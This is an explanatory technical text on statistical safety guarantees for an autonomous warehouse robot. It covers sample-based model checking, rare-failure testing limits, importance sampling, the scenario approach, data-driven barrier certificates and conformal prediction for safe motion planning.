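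Kueffner and colleagues built several confidence sequences into a tool for MDPs with unknown probabilities and counted the samples each needed on standard benchmarks. Their best method needed on average 1.3 times as many samples as the method that needed the fewest on each model. The only earlier sound method they know of needed 50 times as many. Part of the gain comes from using the intervals during sampling to direct it towards the states that matter.

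### Choices left open

All the tests so far assume one frozen policy. A simulator cannot run every policy that a shield permits, so it needs a rule for choosing between waiting, creeping and driving. According to D'Argenio and colleagues, many tools choose at random with equal probabilities and do not draw attention to it. Suppose a person stands two metres from the robot at every decision of a trip and no shield is present. In the earlier model, a robot that chooses at random collides on about 3.6 per cent of trips, and a robot that always drives collides on about 9.5 per cent, so the collision rate under random choices is a poor guide to the worst case.

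D'Argenio and colleagues sample policies as well as runs. Their tool represents a policy by a 32-bit number and computes each choice from that number and the current state, instead of storing the policy as a table. There are about 4.3 billion such numbers, but a model with 100 states and three actions in each has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ policies that fix one action per state. Sampling can find a dangerous policy that a shield permits, which gives a lower bound on the worst risk. It cannot give an upper bound in finite time, because the sample may miss the worst policy.

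Each additional policy adds another chance of error. To hold 95 per cent confidence across 1,000 policies, engineers need 986 clean trips for each policy, compared with 299 for a single policy. The same correction applies when they retrain the robot until a version passes. If they test 20 versions that all have a collision rate of 1 per cent, the probability that at least one completes 299 clean trips is 64 per cent.

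Learning algorithms can search for the worst policy more efficiently than random draws. Wang and colleagues keep an upper and a lower bound on the value of each action in each state, and sample most often where the upper bound is highest. They use the method to determine whether some policy reaches a goal with sufficient probability, and the goal could equally be a collision. The method bounds the error of its answer, but it has to record every state and action it meets, so it loses simulation's advantage of needing little memory.

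### Requirements without a time limit

A simulator can tell whether a collision occurred in a trip of 20 decisions once the trip ends, but no finite run can show that a robot will never collide. Kueffner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a coin tossed forever. The chance of eventually seeing heads is 1 if heads is possible and 0 if it is not, and no finite run of tails can distinguish the two cases. Over 20 decisions, overlooking an event that happens at one decision in 1,000 changes the calculated chance of a collision by at most about 2 percentage points. Over an unlimited horizon, it can change that chance from 0 to 1.

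The usual solution is to assume that every possible transition has at least a known minimum probability, p_min. If p_min is 0.01, the engineers can observe the robot creeping in a given state 299 times and, if no new next state turns up, conclude from the zero-failure bound with 95 per cent confidence that they have not missed one. An algorithm that does this for many states and actions has to divide β among them.

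Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, call knowing p_min, a lower bound on the transition probabilities, a relatively light assumption in many realistic scenarios. They give chemical reactions as an example because chemists typically know bounds on the reaction rates. The assumption is harder to defend for a warehouse. If somebody runs across two grid cells at one decision in 1,000, an assumed p_min of 0.01 is false, and 299 observations will miss the runner 74 per cent of the time. The algorithm would then treat such a move as impossible. Omitting a possible move can also invalidate a proof, but here the omission results from a single wrong number, p_min.

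Other assumptions can take its place. One is that the algorithm is given the possible transitions but not their probabilities. Wang and colleagues use this information for requirements without a time limit, checking the requirement and its negation side by side until a cut-off time settles one of them. Another is that the algorithm is given how long the starting state affects the system's behavior, but Ashok and colleagues point out that this time is at least as hard to compute as the answer itself.

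Simulation can take impractically long even when the assumption holds. Ashok and colleagues describe an earlier method that, for a system of only 12 states, would have to simulate for longer than the age of the universe before updating a single estimate. Their method builds a partial model from the observed transitions, and so often gives reasonably precise results within minutes.

### Very rare failures

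Aviation engineers have long worked with targets as low as one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the zero-failure bound, demonstrating such a rate with 95 per cent confidence would take three billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 340,000 years on one machine, or 340 years on 1,000 machines in parallel. Butler and Finelli made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also examined a popular way around the problem, in which several teams write separate versions of a program and the versions vote on each decision. If the versions fail independently, their failure rates multiply, which makes joint failures far rarer. But testing cannot establish independence at such rates either, because doing so would require measuring very rare joint failures.

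In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by treating the failure rate as uncertain and updating beliefs about it from evidence. If engineers start with no real knowledge of the rate and the system runs for t hours without failure, it has about a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failure. To draw a much stronger conclusion from the same test, they must start with a strong belief about the rate and justify that belief with something other than the test.

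Kalra and Paddock applied the arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Road accidents in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars do at least as well would take 275 million miles without a fatality, or about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating their fatality rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles, enough to produce the roughly 96 fatalities that this precision requires.

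These arguments show that a feasible number of trials gives little support for a claim that the failure rate is very low, not that the systems are unsafe. Testing can easily check whether a system meets the operator's 1 per cent limit, but not the much lower limit that would be realistic for a machine that works among people.

### Making rare failures common

Importance sampling can reduce the number of simulated trials needed to estimate a failure rate. The engineers make failures more frequent in the simulator and then correct for it. In the robot's model, a creep ends in a collision when a person steps forward (probability 0.01) and the brakes fail (0.05), so the probability of a collision is 0.0005. If the engineers raise both probabilities to 0.5, a quarter of the simulated creeps end in a collision. Each collision then counts as (0.01 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.002 of a collision, so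 the average is still 0.0005. Estimating the risk with a standard error of 10 per cent of its value takes about 300 simulated creeps this way, compared with about 200,000 without the change.

The correction needs the original probabilities, so importance sampling works on a model and not on the warehouse floor. If real brakes fail 20 per cent of the time, the corrected result is too low by a factor of four, however many runs the engineers make. The weights are all equal in this example, but in larger models a few rare runs may carry enormous weights, and a sample that misses them gives an estimate that is too low but looks precise. Budde and colleagues show this with a model in which 1 run in 1,000 carries a very large reward. From 500 runs, the normal interval at a nominal 95 per cent contained the true average only about 39 per cent of the time. Sound methods exist, but they need an upper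 limit on the size of a single result.

A related technique, importance splitting, keeps the original probabilities. Whenever a simulated run comes close to a collision, for example when a person has just stepped forward, the program saves that state and starts many new runs from it. It estimates the probability of reaching each stage from the one before and multiplies the estimates.

Engineers can do something similar with physical trials. To show directly that a creep carries a risk of at most 0.0005, they would need 5,990 creeps past a person without a collision. They could instead observe 368 encounters in which nobody steps forward and carry out 72 emergency stops in front of a dummy without a failure. Each result gives a bound with 97.5 per cent confidence, so both bounds hold with at least 95 per cent confidence, and their product is 0.0005. But multiplying them assumes that the brakes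 fail no more often when a real person steps out than in front of the dummy. If dust makes the brakes slip and also hides the floor markings that keep people out of the lane, the two hazards occur together, and the true risk is higher than the product.

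## The scenario approach

Counting collisions gives a certificate for a design that the engineers fixed before the test. Engineers often want to use the same data to choose the design, but then a collision-free record on that data overstates how safe the design is. The scenario approach uses one set of samples both to choose a design and to bound how often it will fail, and the bound accounts for the design having been fitted to those samples.

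### Designing against a sample

Suppose the robot must keep enough clearance from people to stop in time. Its stopping distance varies with the load, the tyres and the floor, and the engineers want the smallest clearance that covers almost every stop. In general, they choose a design x that minimises an objective while satisfying a constraint for almost all values of an uncertain quantity δ. If the constraint had to hold for every conceivable δ, the robot might have to stay so far back that it never entered the aisle. Requiring it to hold for 99 per cent of values normally means knowing the distribution of δ, which nobody does, and the problem is hard to compute even with that knowledge.

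Calafiore and Campi (2004), in *Uncertain convex programs*, studied a simpler substitute. The engineers draw N independent values of δ, called scenarios, and solve the problem with only the N corresponding constraints. For the robot, they run N emergency stops and set the clearance to the longest stopping distance. The violation probability V is then the chance that a new stop exceeds that clearance.

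Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved the central theorem. If the design consists of d numbers, then

P(V > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i) · ε^i · (1 − ε)^(N − i), with i running from 0 to d − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios out of N, and the probability on the left is over the drawing of the N scenarios. If the right-hand side is at most β, the engineers have a PAC guarantee.

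Like the counting bounds, the theorem assumes independent samples from the same distribution as deployment. Each constraint must also be convex in the design, which means that if two designs satisfy it, every blend of the two does as well. The constraint can depend on δ in any way whatever, and the distribution of δ can be anything. (The theorem also assumes that the problem has a best solution and that a fixed rule breaks ties.)

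The sum on the right is the probability of seeing at most d − 1 failures in N trials when the failure rate is ε. Choosing d numbers to fit the data therefore requires as many samples as testing a fixed design while tolerating d − 1 failures. The sample sizes from the collision test also apply here, so choosing a single clearance takes 299 stops, choosing two numbers takes 473, and choosing three takes 628.

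### Why the number of design variables matters

Suppose the engineers let the clearance depend on the load, as a + b × load, and minimise it for a typical load. If they plot the N stops with load on one axis and stopping distance on the other, the solution is a straight line that lies on or above every point. Two points normally determine this line. Removing either one lowers the line at the typical load, but removing any other point doesn't change it. A scenario whose removal changes the solution is called a support constraint, and a convex problem with d variables has at most d of them.

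The guarantee follows from this limit. Suppose the design determined by some d scenarios alone has a violation probability above ε. The probability that it satisfies all the other N − d scenarios is then less than (1 − ε)^(N − d). There are C(N, d) ways to pick the d scenarios, so the chance of ending up with such a design is at most C(N, d) · (1 − ε)^(N − d).

The older bound is loose because it adds up the probabilities for every possible choice of support constraints. Campi and Garatti showed that if a problem always has exactly d support constraints, the sum in their bound is the exact probability of error, so no better bound is possible. With fewer support constraints, the probability of error can only be lower. One of their examples draws 1,650 random points and finds the narrowest strip, measured vertically, that contains them all. The strip has three variables and covers at least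 99 per cent of the distribution with confidence of about 1 − 10⁻⁵. The older bound on the probability of error here is 48.4, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

Now let the robot's clearance depend on ten numbers, covering load, speed, tyre wear and so on. With ε = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the theorem requires about 1,570 stops. A simpler sufficient condition,

N ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/β) + d),

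gives 2,600. It asks for more data than necessary, but it shows that the sample grows linearly with d. It also shows why a very small β is cheap, since only the logarithm of 1/β enters. By the exact formula, Campi and Garatti need 2,942 samples for β = 10⁻⁵, less than twice as many as for β = 0.05.

### Discarding samples

One unusually long stop, perhaps on spilled oil, can determine the clearance for the whole year. The engineers may prefer to drop a few extreme scenarios and accept a weaker bound or collect a larger sample. When the design has only one number to choose, each dropped stop requires as many extra samples as allowing one more failure in a test.

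With more variables, the engineers have many choices of which scenarios to drop, and they choose after seeing the data. The standard bound for k dropped scenarios therefore extends the sum to k + d − 1 and multiplies it by C(k + d − 1, k). It assumes that they fix k beforehand and that the final design violates every scenario they dropped. With ten variables, dropping ten scenarios gives a multiplier of 92,378 and raises the required sample from about 1,570 to about 4,970. *On the exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded constraints* (2020) analyses a removal procedure that has a tighter bound.

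### Waiting to see which samples mattered

Many problems have far fewer support constraints than variables, but the basic theorem's bound is no tighter for them. *Wait-and-judge scenario optimization* (Campi and Garatti, 2016) gives a bound that depends on the number of support constraints found after solving the problem.

Their example draws 1,000 points in 100 dimensions and finds the smallest sphere that contains them. The sphere's centre and radius make 101 variables. The basic theorem guarantees, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶, that at most 15.17 per cent of the distribution lies outside the sphere. But only 28 points, all on the surface, determined the sphere, and using that count lowers the bound to 6.71 per cent. Because the researchers had generated the points, they could work out the true figure, 3.67 per cent. The bound held in all 500 repetitions.

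Campi and Garatti prove that substituting 28 for d in the original theorem is invalid. The number 28 comes from the same random sample as the sphere, and a simple solution to a complicated problem has a slightly weaker guarantee than a solution to a problem that was simple from the start. The correct bound is still close to the 5.97 per cent that the substitution would give.

The confidence also applies only to the whole procedure of solving, counting support constraints and reading off a bound, averaged over all the counts that might occur. Someone who has found 28 support constraints may want to know the risk among just those cases in which the count is 28. Garatti and Campi, in *On Conditional Risk Assessments in Scenario Optimization*, prove that the data alone cannot support a claim about that risk, though a mild prior assumption about the distribution of the count is enough.

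Engineers could also freeze the finished design and test it on fresh data, but such a test can be hard to pass. If all ten variables matter, a clearance rule fitted to 1,570 stops has an average violation probability of about 0.64 per cent, so it would complete 299 fresh stops without a failure only about 17 per cent of the time. *Data-Driven Safe Controller Synthesis for Deterministic Systems* (Chen, Shang and colleagues, 2023) combines the two kinds of evidence in one formula, using the number of support constraints and the number of violations in a separate validation set. In the paper's room-heating example, the combination needed far fewer samples than earlier methods for the same confidence.

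### Problems that are not convex

If a pallet blocks the middle of the aisle, the robot can pass on the left or on the right, but the average of the two routes goes through the pallet. So the constraint is not convex, and the limit of d support constraints no longer holds.

Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) dropped the requirements of convexity and optimisation, so their theory applies to any fixed rule that turns data into a decision. The engineers solve the problem, look for a small subset of the data from which the rule would have produced the same decision, and compute the bound from the subset's size. A route that depends on 12 of 2,000 recorded trips gets a better bound than one that depends on 300. However, the engineers cannot promise a particular ε before seeing the data, because nothing limits the size of the subset in advance. *Scenario optimization with constraint relaxation in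 a non-convex setup* (Garatti and Campi, 2023) extends the approach to designs that may break some of the sampled constraints.

### Barrier certificates from data

The scenario approach can also search for a proof. A barrier certificate is a function B that assigns a number to every state of a system and has three properties:

- B is at most α in every state where the system can start.
- B is at least ρ in every unsafe state, where ρ is greater than α.
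- B never increases from one step to the next.

If B starts at or below α, it can then never reach ρ, so the system stays safe forever. B might be high when the robot is fast and close to a person, and low when it is slow or far away. Samari and colleagues point out that failing to find such a function doesn't prove the system unsafe, because a safe system may have no barrier certificate of the form the engineers tried.

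The third property normally requires a model, since the engineers must know which state comes next. Aminzadeh, Ashoori and colleagues (2024), in *A Physics-Informed Scenario Approach with Data Mitigation for Safety Verification*, describe how data can replace it:

1. The engineers write B as a weighted sum of fixed functions, such as distance, speed and their squares, with unknown weights.
2. They record transitions of the real system, each consisting of a state and the state that followed it.
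3. Each recorded transition gives one constraint, that B must not be higher in the second state than in the first. The constraint is linear in the weights and therefore convex.
4. A solver finds the weights that satisfy all the constraints with the largest margin.

With ten unknowns and about 1,570 independent random transitions, the theorem guarantees with 95 per cent confidence that at most 1 per cent of transitions drawn the same way would break the third property. Because the transitions must be independent, each trip supplies only one.

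### From safe steps to safe trips

The safety argument for a barrier is valid only if the third property holds in every state the robot visits. The data show only that it holds for 99 per cent of sampled transitions, and the robot visits states with a different distribution from the one the engineers sampled.

For example, a metal joint 5 centimetres wide across the floor of a 50-metre aisle takes up 0.1 per cent of the aisle's length. If engineers start their test transitions at random points, nearly all of them miss the joint. A bound of 1 per cent on the share of violating states would be true even if the wheels always slipped on the joint, although every trip through the aisle crosses it and would therefore include a slip.

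Coppola, Peruffo and Mazo (2023), in *Data-driven Abstractions for Verification of Deterministic Systems*, give a mathematical version. The state is a number between 0 and 1 that halves at each step. Once it is at or below a small threshold, the next step also adds one half, so the state jumps back up and the cycle repeats forever. With a threshold of 0.001, a random starting point is at or below the threshold with probability 0.001, but halving brings every run there within ten steps. If the jump were an accident, 99.9 per cent of sampled steps would be safe, yet every run would end in an accident.

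If 1 per cent of transitions are bad, a trip of 20 decisions meets a bad one at most 20 per cent of the time, provided the robot's state at every decision has the same distribution as the sampled states. Coppola and colleagues note that this condition does not hold in general, because the system's own motion changes the distribution after the first step.

Chaining steps together works for shields with an absolute threshold because the 1 per cent limits the risk of the next step from every state the agent reaches, whatever route it takes. It doesn't work for the scenario approach because the 1 per cent there is a share of the states, and every trip may pass through that share.

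### Sampling whole runs

The most direct fix is to treat a complete run as one scenario. Coppola and colleagues record N runs of a fixed length from random starting states and cut each run into short overlapping patterns. They then build a finite model in which one pattern can follow another if the end of the first matches the start of the second. Non-convex scenario theory bounds the probability that a new run of the same length contains a pattern missing from the model. Engineers can then check the model exhaustively and transfer the result to the real system, subject to that bound and its confidence level.

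The guarantee applies to runs of a given length. In the halving example, runs of two steps would hardly ever show the jump, while runs of a dozen steps always would. For an unlimited horizon, Coppola and colleagues must bound the probability that some pattern has not appeared in the data. Their bound covers only deterministic systems, in which the starting state is the sole source of randomness.

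This suits the warehouse well, since every trip has 20 decisions. But each sample uses a whole trip, and whether a trip ends in a collision is rarely a convex function of the robot's settings, so the engineers would usually have to rely on the non-convex bounds.

### Filling the gaps between samples

Engineers can also rule out small bad regions by assuming that the system changes smoothly. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the state by a distance r changes its value by at most L · r. Suppose the functions in the barrier conditions have Lipschitz constant L, each condition holds at every sample with margin m, and every state lies within r of some sample. If L · r ≤ m, the conditions hold in every state. For a deterministic system, this means that every run is safe forever, and the guarantee no longer depends on ε or β.

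Aminzadeh and colleagues apply this to a simple market model in which a price moves between 0.5 and 2.7. They want to show that a price starting between 0.5 and 0.6 never reaches 2.6. From 220,000 samples they keep the 109,971 in which the recorded next price is within 0.005 of a rough physical model's prediction. The solver finds a quadratic barrier with a margin of 0.0053. Every price is within r = 0.00008 of a retained sample, and their Lipschitz constant L is 0.1188, so L · r is about 0.00001, well below the margin.

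That constant describes how fast the third condition changes. The barrier itself changes about ten times faster near the unsafe prices, at roughly 1.19 per unit, but the test still passes easily with this larger figure. About 250 evenly spaced samples would have been enough for this barrier. The authors acknowledge that the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension. This growth matters because the same density in a six-dimensional system would take 250⁶, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁴, samples.

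A Lipschitz constant is also an assumption, and engineers often estimate it from the same kind of data, which makes the guarantee only as certain as the estimate. If the wheels grip on one side of the metal joint's edge and slip on the other, two almost identical positions lead to quite different next states. No usable Lipschitz constant exists there, and an estimate from samples that missed the joint would be far too small.

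For systems with random disturbances, a barrier can rise at some steps. *Data-Driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021) uses a non-negative barrier that starts at 1 or less, is at least λ in unsafe states, and rises by at most c per step on average. The probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is then at most (1 + cT)/λ. Over the robot's 20 decisions, c = 0.05 and λ = 200 would bound this probability at the operator's 1 per cent.

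The method finds such a barrier by sampling states at random and running the system repeatedly from each one to estimate the barrier's average rise. Either kind of sampling can give a wrong result, so the total confidence is 1 minus the sum of their error probabilities. The scenario theorem's ε becomes (m/L)^n, where m is the margin, L is the Lipschitz constant and n is the number of dimensions in the system. If the margin is a tenth of the Lipschitz constant and the program has ten variables, the method needs about 1,570 sampled states in two dimensions and 15.7 million in six, at 95 per cent confidence for the state sampling alone.

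### Safety without a time limit

Even when the risk at every state is bounded, the safety guarantee weakens as steps accumulate. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, avoid this by limiting the number of steps that carry any risk. They first look for a robust invariant set, a region inside the safe set that no possible disturbance can push the system out of. Once the system enters this region, it is certain to stay safe forever, so sampling is needed only for the steps before that.

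The guarantee for reaching the region uses a function that must grow by a fixed factor at each step. Because the function also has an upper limit, the system must arrive within some number of steps K. If each step succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε, the system reaches the region and stays safe for all time with probability at least (1 − ε)^K. With ε = 0.03, this lower bound is 97 per cent for states one step away, 86 per cent for five steps and 63 per cent for fifteen.

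The bound applies at every state because the scenarios are sampled disturbances rather than sampled states. For each one, a solver checks algebraically that the growth condition holds from all the relevant states at once. This is possible only because Wu and colleagues assume that the equations of motion are known exactly. They also assume that disturbances are independent from step to step and follow one unknown distribution that covers a known bounded set.

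Under these premises, Wu and colleagues prove that if the safe set contains no invariant region, every starting state eventually leads to a violation with probability one.

One of their case studies simulates two interacting species under random disturbances, with 99.9 per cent confidence and ε = 0.03. If the function uses all 28 terms of a degree-six polynomial in two variables, their formula requires 2,394 sampled disturbances. The invariant region covers 65.6 per cent of the safe set. With a weaker guarantee for states further out, the method covers 93.7 per cent. In independent simulations, each step succeeded at least 99.6 per cent of the time, compared with the guaranteed 97 per cent, and the safety rates over 1,000 steps were above the certified bounds.

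For the warehouse robot, the invariant region might be a fenced dock where it can park. If the trip to the dock takes at most 20 decisions, a total risk of 1 per cent again requires an ε of about 0.0005. With ten variables and 95 per cent confidence, the simple formula gives about 52,000 sampled disturbances. The unlimited guarantee then covers a robot that makes one trip and stays in the dock, and each further trip adds its own risk. The guarantee also depends on the assumed set of disturbances. If the engineers make this set too large, the invariant region shrinks or disappears, but any guarantee they obtain is still true. If they make it too small, for example by leaving out a forklift that can break through the fence, the dock is not an invariant region and the guarantee fails, however many disturbances they sampled.

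## Conformal prediction for safe planning

A fence separates the robot from people in the dock, but in the aisle its safety depends on where they walk next. Software can predict their paths, often with neural networks whose errors follow no simple formula. Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a margin around each prediction, so that the margin contains the true outcome at a chosen rate. *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer, 2005) sets out the theory. The guarantee holds for any predictor, though a poor one gets a wide margin.

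### The rank argument

Split conformal prediction, a version that needs little computation, divides the recorded data in two. Engineers train the predictor on one part and then run it on the other, the calibration set, which contains n cases that the predictor has never met. Each case gets a score. For the robot, the score is the distance between a person's predicted and actual positions. The margin follows in three steps:

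1. Choose α, the acceptable rate of misses.
2. Compute k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
3. Take the k-th smallest score and draw a circle with that radius around every new prediction.

With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.05, k is 95, so the circle's radius is the 95th smallest calibration error. If these cases and the new one are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks from smallest to largest. The person is outside the circle only if the new error ranks 96th or higher, which has a probability of 5 in 100. For any n, the circle contains the person with probability at least k/(n + 1), which is never less than 1 − α.

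This argument does not depend on the quality of the predictor or the distribution of its errors, but it requires a calibration set separate from the training data, because a predictor usually makes smaller errors on data it was trained on. In their survey, Lindemann and colleagues add that if ties between scores have probability zero, the circle contains the person with probability at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so the radius is not much larger than it needs to be.

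With too few cases, the radius is infinite and therefore unusable. For example, with 50 cases and α = 0.01, k is 51, but there are only 50 scores. The guarantee then holds only because the circle contains the whole warehouse. A finite radius requires n to be at least (1 − α)/α, which is 19 cases for a 5 per cent miss rate and 99 for 1 per cent.

### From circles to a planner

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, use such circles to give a guarantee for a whole trip. Their neural network predicts the positions of all pedestrians at each future step from their positions so far, accounting for how people move around one another. It predicts again whenever new observations arrive.

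Each calibration recording gives one prediction error for each step ahead. The engineers sort the errors for each step separately to get one radius per step, which usually grows with the distance into the future. The safety guarantee requires all the circles the trip relies on to hold at once. By the union bound, the probability that at least one circle misses is at most the sum of their individual miss probabilities. The planner therefore keeps the total within δ over T steps by allowing each circle to miss with probability at most δ/T.

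A model predictive controller then steers the robot. It plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step and plans again. Each time, it searches for the sequence of controls that minimises an objective function while obeying the robot's equations of motion and keeping the planned positions outside the circles. Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from people and the radius for the next step is 0.3 metres. The controller then keeps the robot's next position at least 0.8 metres from the person's predicted position, so if the prediction is wrong by no more than 0.3 metres, the real distance is at least 0.5 metres.

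The theorem guarantees that the robot keeps its distance at all T steps with probability at least 1 − δ, under these premises:

- The calibration recordings and the new trip are independent draws from the same distribution.
- The robot's movements do not change how people walk, so people who step aside for it already violate the theorem's assumptions.
- The robot moves exactly as its equations predict.
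- The optimisation problem has a solution at every decision of the trip.

At each decision, the proof uses only the circle for the next step, because the robot replans before the later circles matter. A trip of T decisions therefore relies on T one-step circles, each with a miss rate of at most δ/T. The later circles help the robot avoid plans that lead to a dead end.

Nobody can check the last premise before the trip, because it depends on what the people do. If the other premises hold, the probability that the program always finds a solution and the robot still comes too close to someone is at most δ. If the program finds no solution, the theorem gives no guarantee. Stopping is the natural fallback, but if people really do ignore the robot, one of them may walk into it.

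### Four pedestrians at an intersection

Lindemann and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated car in CARLA, a driving simulator. Four pedestrians crossed an intersection at random speeds towards random destinations. They used 1,000 recordings to train the predictor, 1,500 to calibrate it and 100 to test the car, with δ set at 5 per cent. In each 30-second run, the car made two decisions per second and planned five seconds ahead. It broke its safety distance in 1 of the 100 runs. The 95 per cent Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the true rate is 4.7 per cent, so the result only just supports the 5 per cent claim.

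The tested planner also differed from the one in the theorem in three ways. A run had 60 decisions, but the researchers divided δ by 30 because they had limited calibration data. Each circle could then miss with probability 1 in 600, which adds up to 10 per cent over 60 decisions. Dividing by 60 would have required only 1,199 recordings, but with 1,500 the radius would have been the largest error in the calibration set. For each number of steps ahead, they also used the smallest radius from any time in the run, on the grounds that the radii were similar. Finally, the simulated car did not exactly follow the equations, so they added slack variables, which let a plan enter a circle, with a penalty, when it could not stay outside.

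*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) addresses this last difficulty by applying the rank argument to the vehicle itself. It scores the gap between the path a simple model predicts and the path the vehicle actually takes, then tightens the planning constraints by the resulting threshold. The method does not assume exact motion, but it needs calibration data drawn from the same kind of planning problems the vehicle will face.

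### One score for a whole trip

In a second simulation by Lindemann and colleagues, a robot moved among three pedestrians for 20 steps. The circles contained the pedestrians at every step in 498 of 500 test recordings, or 99.6 per cent, although the target was 95 per cent. Much of this excess comes from the union bound, which is exact only if no recording has misses at more than one step. A pedestrian who suddenly turns round can cause misses at several steps in a row.

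The union bound also needs a lot of data. For the warehouse robot's 1 per cent target, each of the 20 steps may miss with probability 0.05 per cent, so a finite radius takes at least 1,999 calibration trips. The engineers can instead give each trip a single score, its worst prediction error over the 20 steps. If a new trip's worst error is within the radius, so is its error at every step, and the engineers apply the rank argument only once, at α = 0.01.

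| | Union bound over 20 steps | One score per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted miss rate per score | 0.05% | 1% |
| Fewest calibration trips for a finite radius | 1,999 | 99 |
| Fewest trips if the radius is the second-largest score | 3,999 | 199 |

The 99 trips contain 1,980 one-step errors, and the radius is the largest of them. If errors at different steps were independent and equally distributed, this radius would be about the same size as the radius that the union bound gives with 1,999 trips. The trip score needs fewer trips because it pools the steps.

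Pooling works well if the errors are similar at every step, as they tend to be for one-step predictions. It works badly for a long prediction made all at once. Suppose the predictor is rarely wrong by more than 0.1 metres at step 1 but often wrong by 2 metres at step 20. The last step then determines the worst error, and the robot must leave a gap of more than 2 metres even around a person whose next position it can predict almost exactly.

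Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, solve this by multiplying the error at each step t by a weight w_t before taking the maximum. If the rank argument gives the threshold C for this score, the radius at step t is C/w_t. With weights of 10 for the first step and 0.5 for the last, a threshold of 1.2 gives radii of 0.12 and 2.4 metres. Engineers choose the weights by optimisation to make the threshold as small as possible, using data that they then leave out of the calibration. If they used the same recordings for both, the scores would no longer be exchangeable.

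For simulated pedestrians and a target of 95 per cent, Cleaveland and colleagues measured an average coverage of 95.6 per cent with the weighted score and 99.5 per cent with the union bound, over 100 random splits of the data. The weighted score also gave much smaller circles. For predictions of a fighter jet's altitude, average coverage was 95.3 and 99.3 per cent respectively, but the weighted score reduced the margins less. The researchers suspect that this is because the pedestrian errors had longer tails, which enlarge the margins at the very high ranks that the union bound requires.

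### What marginal coverage leaves open

The probability in the rank argument is an average over draws of both the calibration set and the new trip. But the engineers draw the calibration set only once, and the robot uses the resulting radius on every trip. If that set happens to contain few difficult trips, the radius will be too small all year.

With 99 calibration trips and one score per trip, the radius is the largest of the 99 scores. It covers less than 97 per cent of future trips when all 99 scores fall among the lowest 97 per cent of possible scores, which happens with probability 0.97⁹⁹, or about 5 per cent. In general, coverage is below x with probability x⁹⁹, so it follows a Beta(99, 1) distribution. Its average is 99 per cent, as the guarantee requires, but 37 per cent of calibration sets give lower coverage. An operator who calibrates the robot separately in each of 20 warehouses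 can expect about one to have a miss rate above 3 per cent.

For continuous scores, the survey by Lindemann and colleagues gives the general distribution of coverage across calibration sets, which narrows as the sets grow. With 999 trips, the radius is the tenth-largest score, and 5 per cent of calibration sets give coverage below about 98.4 per cent. Engineers who want a guarantee about the set they actually drew can instead use the largest score from 299 trips as the radius. Coverage is then at least 99 per cent for 95 per cent of calibration sets, the same PAC guarantee that 299 emergency stops gave for a single clearance.

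The collision rate is usually lower than the miss rate, because a person outside the circle may have walked away from the robot.

Average coverage over all trips can hide much lower coverage on some of them. Suppose 1 trip in 20 passes a packing station where people turn without warning. If the circles hold on 99.8 per cent of the other trips, an overall coverage of 99 per cent leaves only about 84 per cent for the trips past the station. Engineers can calibrate the two kinds of trip separately, but each kind then needs its own 99 recordings, and the engineers must define the groups without looking at the calibration errors. *KEPT* (Kim and Kim, 2026) calibrates a separate margin for each of four levels of severity for vehicles in smoke-filled tunnels, because a single margin was too small in thick smoke and so large in clear air that it closed passable routes.

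Their work also shows that an average guarantee can fail for the cells a planner chooses. The margin covers each unsafe cell of the map about 90 per cent of the time, but the planner chooses which cells to enter from the same faulty map. It tends to favour a gap that exists only because a wall appears farther away than it is. Kim and Kim therefore treat coverage of the cells the vehicle enters as a separate assumption, which they do not establish. Circles around pedestrians avoid the problem as long as people ignore the robot, because the error in predicting a person's path is then the same whichever route the robot takes.

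### Filters for learned controllers

*Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments* (Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann, 2023) keeps a controller trained by reinforcement learning and corrects its output, whereas a planner that solves an optimisation problem replaces the robot's existing controller. At each step, the method simulates the controller seven steps ahead among the predicted positions of the other agents. A second neural network, the filter, takes this plan and the conformal radii and returns a new sequence of controls. The filter is trained with rewards for staying close to the original path and penalties for entering the circles defined by those radii. The robot carries out the first control and repeats the process.

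The researchers tested the filter in a simulator with two, four or six other agents, running 1,000 trials for each number. With four agents, the unfiltered controller had 49 collisions and 14 time-outs. The filter reduced collisions to 10 and time-outs to 8, but raised the average time to the goal from 7.5 to 8.3 seconds. They also trained a filter for ORCA, a more cautious rule-based controller that had only 3 collisions but 27 time-outs. That filter reduced collisions to 2 and time-outs to 15. A version with margins based on a Gaussian distribution took 10.1 seconds on average to reach the goal.

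The filter is much weaker than a shield because the training penalty only discourages the network from entering the circles. Strawn and colleagues' guarantee therefore assumes that the filter has achieved its objective, which they acknowledge may not hold when training is approximate. A program could use a few distance calculations at each step to check that the proposed path stays outside the circles, but it would still need a fallback for paths that fail.

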